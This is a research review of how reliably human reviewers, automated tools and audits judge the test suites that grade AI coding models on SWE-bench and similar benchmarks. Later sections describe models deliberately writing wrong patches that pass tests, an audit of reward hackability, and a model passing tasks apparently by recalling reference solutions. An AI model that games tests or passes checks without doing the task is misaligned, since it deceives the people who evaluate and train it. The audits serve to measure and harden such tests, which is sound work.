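A true property can still permit unacceptable behaviour, so a reviewer has to check whether everything a specification allows is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this, using robots instead of programs. Their 62 participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home, along with a specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the timing of events. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" or "invalid because some permitted plan loses".

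Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants recognised most of the valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer would make the same mistake if they read a specification of the duplicate remover, checked that the obvious program satisfied it, and stopped there.

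Neither translating the formulas into English nor drawing them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English. So unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 most familiar were highly confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

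Most participants were members of the public, and none had practised the task. Experiments with trained people have produced better but still mixed results. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students in a specification course interpreted the symbols of Z, another formal language, correctly 89% of the time. This fell to 79% for logical implications and 63% for operations that the specification defined only partly. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable by people, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

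Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people consider more possibilities. They had 55 participants judge specifications for a similar game as either valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that the specification allowed before calling it valid, or one losing route that it allowed before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, software also told participants whether each route met the specification.

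Average accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The exercise may have been too lenient towards answers of "valid", because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. For a reviewer of tests, the equivalent of a losing route is a wrong program that meets every inferred rule. Asking reviewers to look for such a program before every approval would be stricter, but a reviewer who failed to find one still couldn't be certain that none exists.

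### Asking about examples instead of rules

People may find it easier to judge one concrete case than everything a rule allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those people were right more often than Siu and colleagues' own participants, but they were also better trained and had only two answers to choose from.

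TiCoder (2024) applies the idea to code generation. It shows people example tests, and they approve or reject each one to clarify what they want. Suppose a model has written the four duplicate removers from the first example, and software looks for an input on which they give different outputs. It might show the person a test in which [2, 1, 2] should give [2, 1]. Approving that test eliminates the program that sorts and the one that compares neighbours. Approving a second test, in which [3, 3, 3] should give [3], eliminates the program that drops only second copies. Only the right program is left, and both examples can go straight into the test suite.

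The procedure resembles Bergadano and Gunetti's, except that a person supplies the correct outputs. People no longer have to imagine the wrong programs, which is the hardest part of judging a suite. They can also settle questions they had not thought about when they wrote the request.

People are only asked about inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. Python treats 1 and 1.0 as equal, so all four duplicate removers would treat them as copies, and nobody would ask the person whether that was right. Wrong answers are another problem, because they eliminate the correct program. If people judge each example correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they answer five in a row correctly only 59% of the time.

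It also matters who answers. If a hired reviewer has to guess, their approval gives the guess the appearance of a requirement.

### Documented behaviour that no test checks

Paul and Holmes used inferred specifications to look for missing tests in ten widely used Java libraries. Their tool, BFinder, prompts a language model with a method's code and Javadoc to list the behaviours a developer would expect, usually in one sentence each. A model then reads the tests that call the method and decides which of these behaviours they check.

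One method in the Commons Lang library returns an empty array. BFinder listed two behaviours for it, that the array has no elements and that every call returns the same array object. The method's only test checks that the array is empty. This test runs every line of the method, but it would still pass if somebody changed the method to create a new array each time.

Across 8,922 methods, BFinder listed 20,729 behaviours. Paul and Holmes estimate that 93% of these are things a developer would really expect. BFinder flagged 5,083 behaviours as untested. To see how many of these were genuine gaps, a second model sorted them, and two people labelled 50 from each of its two groups:

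| Second model's verdict | Behaviours | Genuine gaps in the sample | Estimated genuine gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 4,722 | 38 of 50 | 3,589 |
| Already tested | 361 | 5 of 50 | 36 |

The total of 3,625 is 17.5% of all behaviours, and the share ranges from 6.6% to 29.3% in individual libraries. Paul and Holmes call 17.5% a lower bound because BFinder may have overlooked some behaviours and wrongly counted others as tested. But the estimate depends on a small sample, and its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

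Methods with over 90% line coverage made up 92% of all the methods and contained 85% of the flagged behaviours, so high coverage gave hardly any protection. Mutation scores were more informative. Methods that scored 70% or less had, on average, about two and a half times as many flagged behaviours as those that scored over 90%. Even so, 30% of the methods with a perfect mutation score had at least one flagged behaviour.

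Many of the gaps concerned errors, side effects, and null or empty inputs. Paul and Holmes found no category inherently hard to test. Five gaps led them to inconsistencies in the libraries, which they reported and the maintainers then fixed.

This approach appeals to reviewers mainly because the software suggests what might be missing and the person only has to confirm it. The two people who labelled the sample, who also wrote the paper, agreed well on which gaps were genuine, with a kappa of 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They had several years of experience with Java but no answer key, so their agreement shows that they were consistent but not that they were right. About 71% of the flagged behaviours were genuine gaps, so checking the list is a reasonable use of a reviewer's time.

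BFinder could still miss the fault in the duplicate-removal suite. The test on [1, 1, 2] compares the whole output, including its order, so a model could reasonably label it as checking "keeps the order of first appearance". That behaviour would then count as tested, even though a program that sorts its output would also pass. A list of behaviours can show that no test addresses a requirement, but it gives little indication of whether the chosen inputs would expose a faulty program.

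BFinder also reads the code, so some of the behaviours it lists may come from the code rather than the documentation. If the code is faulty, the list may include the fault as expected behaviour.

### Reviewing a training task with inferred rules

A reviewer of a SWE-bench task could run the tests on the reference solution and have a tool like Daikon list the properties that always held. Asking whether the issue text requires each property is more useful than asking only whether the property is true, because people tend to say yes to the latter, and a property may be true only because of how the reference solution happens to work.

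If the text does not require a property, the reviewer has two possible explanations to check. The property, such as "the output is sorted", may have held only because no test used an input that would violate it, in which case the suite needs another test. Or a test may enforce the property, as when an assertion checks for the exact wording of a warning, in which case the suite will reject correct programs that lack the property.

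Inferring rules from runs of the reference solution won't reveal a requirement that the solution ignores. Suppose a function should leave its input unchanged but doesn't. Daikon would discard the rule "the input is unchanged" as soon as a run contradicted it, and the reviewer would have to notice its absence from a long list. To catch that kind of fault, the rules have to come from the issue text or the documentation, preferably before any person or model has looked at the code. SWE-bench issues are short, so many tasks will have requirements that no tool can infer from the text and only the project's developers could confirm.

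## Expert reviews of the tests that grade coding models

Most of the experiments so far used programs small enough to understand in an hour. Since 2024, companies that evaluate coding models have had professional developers judge the tests for tasks from large, real codebases. There were no known correct answers to check these judgments against, but other teams have since re-examined many of the same tasks and found some of what the first reviewers missed.

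### The 2024 review of SWE-bench

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task separately. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, but they had time to get to know the code. They also had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labelled carefully.

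According to OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, each reviewer had to:

1. read the issue text, without following links or reading the discussion below it, and rate from 0 to 3 how unclear it was;
2. read the reference solution and the new tests, and rate from 0 to 3 how likely the tests were to reject reasonable solutions;
3. estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for the task;
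4. answer yes or no to whether there was any other major reason not to use the task, with room for an explanation.

OpenAI treated a rating of 2 or 3 as serious and used the harshest of the three reviewers' ratings, so a single reviewer could exclude a task. At least one reviewer objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the issue text in 38.3%. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the sample because of these objections and other problems that reviewers reported. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, and acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

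The filter seems to have removed unfair tasks. GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33% of those the reviewers approved. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the reviewers had not simply removed the hard ones.

However, the second question is only about false rejection. Reviewers who noticed that the tests would accept a wrong program had to think of reporting it under "other" issues. OpenAI's announcement lists tests that are easy to game as an example of such an issue, but the reviewers' instructions do not. The three original tests for the duplicate remover would deserve a 0, the best score on this scale, because every correct program passes them, even though the incorrect sorting program also passes.

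One of OpenAI's examples of a good task has the same weakness. A function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashes on a particular expression, and the new test checks the function's result for only that expression. The reviewer gave the test a 0, the best score, and remarked that it would cover all possible solutions. That correctly answers the question of whether valid solutions would pass, but a program that handled only this one expression would pass too.

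*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuse these ratings and call them assessments of "test coverage". A reader could easily take this to mean that the reviewers had also looked for wrong programs.

### How far the reviewers agreed

OpenAI published the individual ratings. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* converts each one to a yes or no, counting 2 and 3 as objections, and keeps only the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. For the ratings of the tests, a manual check then removed 148 tasks and left 833, so the reviewers had agreed on 981 of the 1,699 tasks, or 58%.

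| Verdict on the tests | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers objected | 321 | 19% |
| The reviewers disagreed | 718 | 42% |
| All three cleared the tests | 660 | 39% |

The last row assumes that the reviewers had cleared all 148 removed tasks. OpenAI's figure of 61.1% supports this, because it leaves almost exactly 660 tasks without an objection.

To judge whether 58% is high, one needs to know how often the reviewers would have agreed by chance. Oliva and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance:

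α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the share of pairs of reviewers who disagreed about a task and D_e is the share one would expect if their verdicts had nothing to do with the task. For the tests, alpha was 0.41, well below the 0.67 that Oliva and colleagues consider the minimum for reliable labels. The three reviewers split on 718 of 1,699 tasks, and in each split two of the three pairs disagree, so D_o is (2/3) × (718/1,699), or 0.28, and D_e must be about 0.48. If each reviewer objects to a share q of the tasks, D_e equals 2q(1 − q), which makes q about 39%. Three people objecting at random at that rate would be unanimous on 28% of tasks. The reviewers were unanimous on 58%, but the result still depended heavily on how OpenAI combined their verdicts. OpenAI excluded a task if any reviewer objected to its tests, which ruled out 61% of tasks. A majority vote would have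 ruled out about 38%, and requiring all three to object would have ruled out 19%.

Reviewers agreed less about the issue text, with an alpha of at most 0.24. At least one reviewer found the issue unclear in about 650 tasks, but all three did in only 61.

Some of this disagreement may arise because reviewers know a project to different degrees, not because any of them made a mistake. *TestJack* (2026) points out that people who write tasks leave out whatever they expect any reader to infer, and that what a reader can infer depends on what they already know.

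Oliva and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried to repeat OpenAI's review on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. Seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, spent a week practising on OpenAI's published ratings and met daily to settle differences. Two of them then rated each task. Over the seven weeks of the main review, alpha for the tests ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. It was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest in a week with tasks from SQLGlot, a database query tool whose subject the team did not know well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large reviews of this kind are impractical without people who actively contribute to each project.

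Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* leaves out 148 tasks, all of which all three reviewers had cleared. In most of them, the tests require an exact error message that the issue doesn't mention. The two researchers who checked the tasks could not agree on the rest. They removed the tasks instead of correcting the labels because the reviewers' written reasons would no longer have matched the labels. If the researchers were right, all three reviewers missed the problem in up to 22% of the tasks they had all cleared, even though OpenAI's instructions had specifically warned them about new error messages.

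For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a second panel, made up of 68 outsourced reviewers, applied OpenAI's guidelines to 2,456 tasks in other programming languages, with two reviewers per task. They agreed about the tests in 86% of tasks, compared with 72% for a pair of OpenAI's reviewers. But the same check removed 384 tasks, about 23% of those that both reviewers had cleared. This is similar to the first panel's figure, so higher agreement did not mean fewer mistakes of this kind.

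These percentages are probably too high, because a test that requires an exact message isn't always unfair. In one of the removed tasks, a Django command should show a readable error when somebody types "twelve" instead of a number. The test expects the message "invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's argument parser writes that text, so most sensible fixes would produce it without the developer having to guess the wording. The three reviewers may well have been right to clear this test.

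### Flaws in the approved tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It examined the 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), although all three of each task's original reviewers had approved it.

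In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced details of one solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide, meaning they checked behaviour not requested in the description. Another 5.1% had various other problems. The table shows an example of each main type, followed by two examples from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026).

| Task | What the issue asks for | What the tests also require |
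|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | Diagrams that show Python type hints | A helper function named get_annotation |
| sympy-18199 | A missing solution to one kind of equation | Repairs for two other reported issues |
| django-16667 | No crash when a form receives a huge year | The exact return value "0-0-0" |
| django-13794 | A template filter that joins two kinds of text | Addition of two delayed integer values |

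The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose by looking at failures, not all 500. A test that rejects correct programs makes failure more likely, so such tests must be more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. If the engineers judged the 82 flawed tasks correctly, the overall rate is at least 82 out of 500, or about 16%, even if the other 362 tasks have no flaws.

The real rate could be much higher, since a model can pass an unfair test if it happens to choose the same detail as the developers or has seen their code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests need a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't require. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the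 reference solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Higher scores might therefore reflect better memory of the projects, and OpenAI stopped reporting them.

The selection has the opposite effect on false acceptances. A suite that accepts wrong programs is easy to pass, so few tasks with such suites would have been among those o3 failed. The audit therefore provides very little evidence about weak tests.

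Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to judge all 500 tasks, after checking the judges against tasks on which earlier human reviews or other evidence left little doubt. The judges found tests that demand unstated details in 23% of the approved tasks. The rate was 85% among tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, and 5% among tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. A sample of hard tasks can therefore greatly overstate how common such tests are.

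Aggarwal and Hu then tried to confirm the verdicts by running code. They had a language model loosen the unstated requirements in the tests, then reran 2,186 solutions that had failed the original versions, and 61% passed. Some of the solutions that passed are probably wrong, because a weaker test lets more wrong programs through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had criticised, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those, the solutions they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The experiment is good evidence that approved suites reject many correct programs, but 61% is an upper limit on the share of failed solutions that were correct.

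### Requirements that the description leaves out

Aggarwal and Hu define tests as too strict if a competent developer on the project who hasn't seen the tests or the original fix could reasonably write a correct solution that fails them.

Reviewers are fairly well placed to notice when tests demand details that the issue description doesn't give, because they can check each name, value and message in the tests against the description. If get_annotation appears in the tests but not in the description, they only have to decide whether a developer would have chosen that name anyway. Missing tests are harder to notice because they give reviewers nothing to check.

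Estimates of how often this happens vary with the definition. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection, which found that 10% of the issues lacked necessary information such as names or exact strings. *PAIChecker* (2026) covers a broader set of mismatches between issues and pull requests, and Aggarwal and Hu give its figure for SWE-bench Verified as 13.6%. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) mentions work by Ganhotra on "hidden naming contracts", where the tests use a name that appears in neither the issue nor the existing code.

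A reviewer who finds that the tests check an unstated requirement can either loosen the tests or add the requirement to the task description. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a case where the tests were loosened. The task was to make a setting accept a newer kind of text string alongside an older one, but the tests also required the program to convert the older kind into the newer one, as the reference solution did. Three solutions by Claude Opus that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones.

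Adding to the description is easier, and the tests can stay as they are. But it also changes the task, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes. Telling the model to return "0-0-0" for a huge year makes the test fair, although the person who reported the crash never asked for that value. The tests then match the description but may not match the intended behaviour. Too much detail can also give the solution away. In *Longtail-SWE*, an auditing program hid such hints in the descriptions of 56 of the 202 tasks.

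### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February 2026, takes the second approach. Each of its 731 public tasks lists requirements and describes any new interfaces, so that models don't have to guess them. The tasks are also longer, and their reference solutions often change several files.

In July, OpenAI reported an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter first analysed the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They had to form their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they read the filter's analysis. Separately, AI agents investigated the same tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision.

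| Verdict | Engineers | AI agents with a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 249 (34.1% of 731) | 200 (27.4%) |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests | 9.4% of 731 | 4.1% |

Low coverage here means that the tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in more than twice as many tasks as the agents did. Unlike in 2024, the reviewers had a category for it, and they used it for roughly 69 tasks. Professional developers evidently do look for false acceptances when asked. Checking whether they were right about these tasks requires running incomplete solutions against the tests.

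The engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. Failed attempts are an obvious signal for a filter to use, but weak tests mostly let attempts pass. The unreviewed tasks may therefore include many with weak tests, so 9.4% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

The engineers may also have been too ready to find fault, since they reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had already flagged. They judged 87% of these broken. If OpenAI had mixed in some tasks that the filter had passed, it could have measured how often the filter missed a problem and how often the engineers objected to an ordinary task. The engineers and the agents did identify similar problems, and their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

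The added requirements had not stopped tests from checking unstated details either. Aggarwal and Hu's judges found such details in the tests for 35% of the public tasks, although nobody has measured how often the judges are wrong on this benchmark.

### Repairing the tasks

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark. After earlier rounds of revision, they used AI agents to search for remaining defects in two ways. In the first, an agent compared each task description with the tests and the reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed the results. In the second, strong coding agents attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task was responsible for each failure.

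The two searches flagged 200 tasks, 39 of which only the second found. Some overly strict tests apparently look reasonable until somebody writes a different solution and sees it fail. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac, using an application's folder name if it could not read the proper name. Agents returned "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". Once the description included an instruction to drop the ".app" ending, all five systems in a later comparison solved the task.

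Twenty-three engineers, each working in a language they use professionally, spent 404 hours checking the agent's flags. For every claim, they had to say whether it was correct and cite the line that proved it. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In 26 of these, the agent had wrongly claimed that the description revealed the solution.

If the description was at fault, an engineer edited it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the edited description. Dan and colleagues released the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than another opinion because it shows that the suite accepts at least one correct program besides the reference, though it doesn't show that the suite rejects any incorrect ones.

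The table counts each task once, under its main defect. It includes the changes from a final pass over the whole benchmark.

| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
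| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but about half of those 480 had faults in the grading set-up, which a person reading the tests would seldom notice. Among the faults a reader could have found, the most common was unstated requirements, which affected 141 tasks.

Insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34 tasks, or 4.7%, which is close to the 4.1% that OpenAI's agents found and about half the share its engineers found. The two projects used different definitions, so the gap from the engineers' figure may not mean much. But agents had first flagged most of the 34 tasks, and the reviewing engineers' job was to confirm or reject those flags, so they could correct false alarms but had little chance to add defects the agents had missed.

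The engineers also did not write new tests, so they discarded nearly all the tasks in this group. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

After the repairs, the best system solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system. The suites now therefore rarely reject correct solutions from these systems. But suites that are too lenient would also produce high scores, so these results are much weaker evidence that the suites reject incorrect solutions.

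### What a review costs

Oliva and colleagues recorded the time they spent on their own review and estimated how long OpenAI's had taken. The table also lists the hours that Dan and colleagues report.

| Review | Tasks | Hours | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, three reviewers per task (estimate) | 1,699 | 2,265 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Gym, two reviewers per task | 840 | 882 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, flagged tasks only | 200 | 404 | 2.0 |

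In Oliva and colleagues' review, one person typically needed 20 to 40 minutes per task, and often up to two hours more to get used to a new project. The team estimated that reviewing 1,000 tasks by hand would cost about $100,000.

At that price, reviewing the roughly 10,000 environments described in *GLM-5* would cost about $1 million. A developer who wanted 10,000 approved tasks from reviewers as strict as OpenAI's would have to start with about 31,500 and spend $3.2 million. A large company could afford this, but a university group usually could not.

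Training sets also cover many more projects than SWE-bench's 12. If 10,000 tasks came from 2,000 projects and two reviewers each needed two hours to get to know each project, they would spend a total of 8,000 hours before judging a single test. They would still know the code much less well than its maintainers do.

It is also hard for people to keep doing this work well. All seven of Oliva and colleagues' reviewers reported significant burnout. The team considered adding a moderator to settle disagreements, as OpenAI had done, but estimated that this would take 25% more time. They instead built an AI reviewer, which costs about $5 per 1,000 tasks but is much less accurate on tests than on issue texts.

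## Checking test suites by running wrong programs

A reviewer who reads a test suite has to imagine the wrong programs it might accept, but an auditor can collect programs that have already passed it and look for mistakes in them. Any mistake shows that the suite accepts at least one wrong program, even if its reviewers judged it adequate.

The usual method is differential testing:

1. Take a program that passes the suite. It may be a model's honest attempt, or somebody may have written it to get past the tests without doing the task.
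2. Generate inputs that the suite doesn't contain.
3. Run the program and the reference solution on each input and compare the results.
4. Decide whether each difference is an error.

On three different numbers in random order, the duplicate remover that sorts disagrees with the requested one five times out of six, so a few random lists would expose it without anyone having to think of sorting in advance. The fourth step still takes judgement. A program that treated 1 and 1.0 as different values would also disagree with the reference, and the request doesn't specify which program is right.

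### From short functions to real projects

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with about ten tests each. ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs per task, and software then varied them, for example by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list. This framework, EvalPlus, produced an extended benchmark called HumanEval+, which has 764 tests per task on average. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original benchmark to 76.2% on the extended one, and nearly all of the 26 models tested scored lower.

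One of the wrong programs was meant to return the sorted, distinct values that two lists have in common. It sorted the values and then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The original tests used small numbers that happened to come out sorted, but the program returns the values out of order when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

Liu and colleagues also looked for a small selection of the new tests that would catch most of the mistakes the full set catches. They tried three ways of choosing tests to add to the originals. The table shows GPT-4's score under each. A lower score means the tests catch more of its mistakes.

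| Tests | Average number per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to match the full set's branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to reject the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests | 764 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen for coverage account for a fifth of the total fall, those chosen to catch mutants account for just under half, and those chosen to catch other models' wrong programs account for four fifths. The last group has two more tests per task, which may explain part of its lead. Still, real wrong programs seem to predict the next model's mistakes better than mutants do.

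Differential testing is harder in a large codebase, where a tester first has to work out how to reach the changed code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches (code changes) that three AI tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that passed its tests. They began by running every test in each project, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed at least one of the developers' existing tests outside those files.

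Next, they showed GPT-4o mini each patch alongside the reference solution and asked for a test that one would pass and the other would fail. They ran each test 20 times on both versions and discarded any with inconsistent results. At least one test remained for 29.6% of the patches. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. They extrapolated from the 22, added patches that only the developers' own tests had exposed, and estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The figure would be about 31% if every undecided patch were also wrong.

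Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one task, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real coordinates in a particular mode. The patch removed the error by switching off the check in that mode, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests from the issue, the code and the existing tests. Two of the researchers reviewed any patch that behaved differently from the reference. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of its two inputs, but the original test only tried missing data in both at once. One patch passed that test but failed when only one input had missing data.

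They also found 79 wrong patches that had passed because the grading software parsed the test logs incorrectly, in some cases treating a comment as a test name. A reviewer who read only the tests could not have noticed this fault.

### Larger audits in 2026

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write new tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified, including some for relevant lines of code that no test had run. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added further tests to reject those that also passed the new ones. The final suites rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 best submissions that had passed the original tests. They rejected at least one such patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

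On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. One reason for the difference may be that SWE-ABS targets deliberately wrong patches. Its first batch of tests caught patches on 190 tasks. Targeting unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, and then targeting the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The researchers inspected the new tests and found 53 tasks where the tests required details of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a password to text before passing it on, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't already text.

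*TestJack* describes an audit in which an AI agent lists the requirements in the task description, searches each program for likely violations, and writes a test for each one. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the program fails it. A second agent, instructed not to infer requirements from the reference solution, then discards tests of anything the description doesn't require. If a requirement is only implied and more than half of the models don't implement it, the system attributes the failure to the description instead of the program.

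This procedure refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing programs written by recent models. The table shows the results by benchmark. Its last column estimates the share of wrong programs that each suite accepts, assuming that the refuted programs and those that failed the original tests are all wrong and the rest are right.

| Benchmark | Passing programs | Refuted | Share refuted | Wrong programs accepted |
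|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, before repair | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of refuted programs varies sevenfold, but the last column hardly varies, so by this estimate all five suites are about equally lenient. They differ mainly in how often the models succeed, which after the refutations is about 74% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 26% on DeepSWE. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since a program that passes equally lenient tests is more likely to be wrong on a harder task. The true figures in the last column may be higher, because some programs that failed the original tests were probably right.

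### How the result depends on the searcher

The audits so far mostly examined patches by models that were trying to solve the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead asked models to pass the tests without solving the task. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the attacking model received the issue, the tests for the new behaviour and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and could propose up to three patches.

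Another model then wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which were described in the issue. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that gave a different result from the reference on any of them. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
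| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The suites were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the searcher as well as the suite. The same model also finds more when it tries again. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but on 35 different tasks across the three. A low rate may therefore mean only that the search was not thorough enough.

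Searchers can also report too many wrong programs. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the reference solution. Counting every pass as a successful attack would have raised its rate from 22.4% to 28.6%. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31% of its passing patches still matched the reference. The model may have remembered the original fix, or fixing the problem may have been the shortest way to pass the tests.

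In training, the model that receives the reward does the searching. It normally sees neither the tests nor the reference solution, so its search is harder than that of Rajan's attackers. But it may get many more attempts, and training reinforces whatever passes. None of the three rates in the table directly predicts what such a model will find.

A hackable task does not necessarily inflate the scores of ordinary models either. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan found that most of this gap arose because some tasks are hard to pass by any means, right or wrong. After Rajan allowed for that and pooled the three runs, a modest but statistically significant effect remained.

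### Deciding whether a difference is an error

The 51 patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided show why the last step is difficult. In one task, matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user saved a figure to a file. Both the patch and the reference solution fix the crash, but when the figure is loaded again, it has a canvas (the surface it is drawn on) only with the reference solution. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour the user wanted, and more tests would only confirm that the two differ.

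Audits can reach very different totals depending on how they handle such cases. TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing programs on DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from a later version of the same benchmark and found that 542, or 40%, differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter AI review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all the patches checked. The audits covered different models and patches, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counted as an error. Neither audit used human labels for the disputed cases, so it is hard to tell which is more accurate.

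Rajan applied the same check to programs that developers had already used or released for training. The developers had selected these programs for passing their tests, so the tests had served as a reward.

| Training set | Programs checked | Differ on a case the issue describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Not reported | 2.3% |

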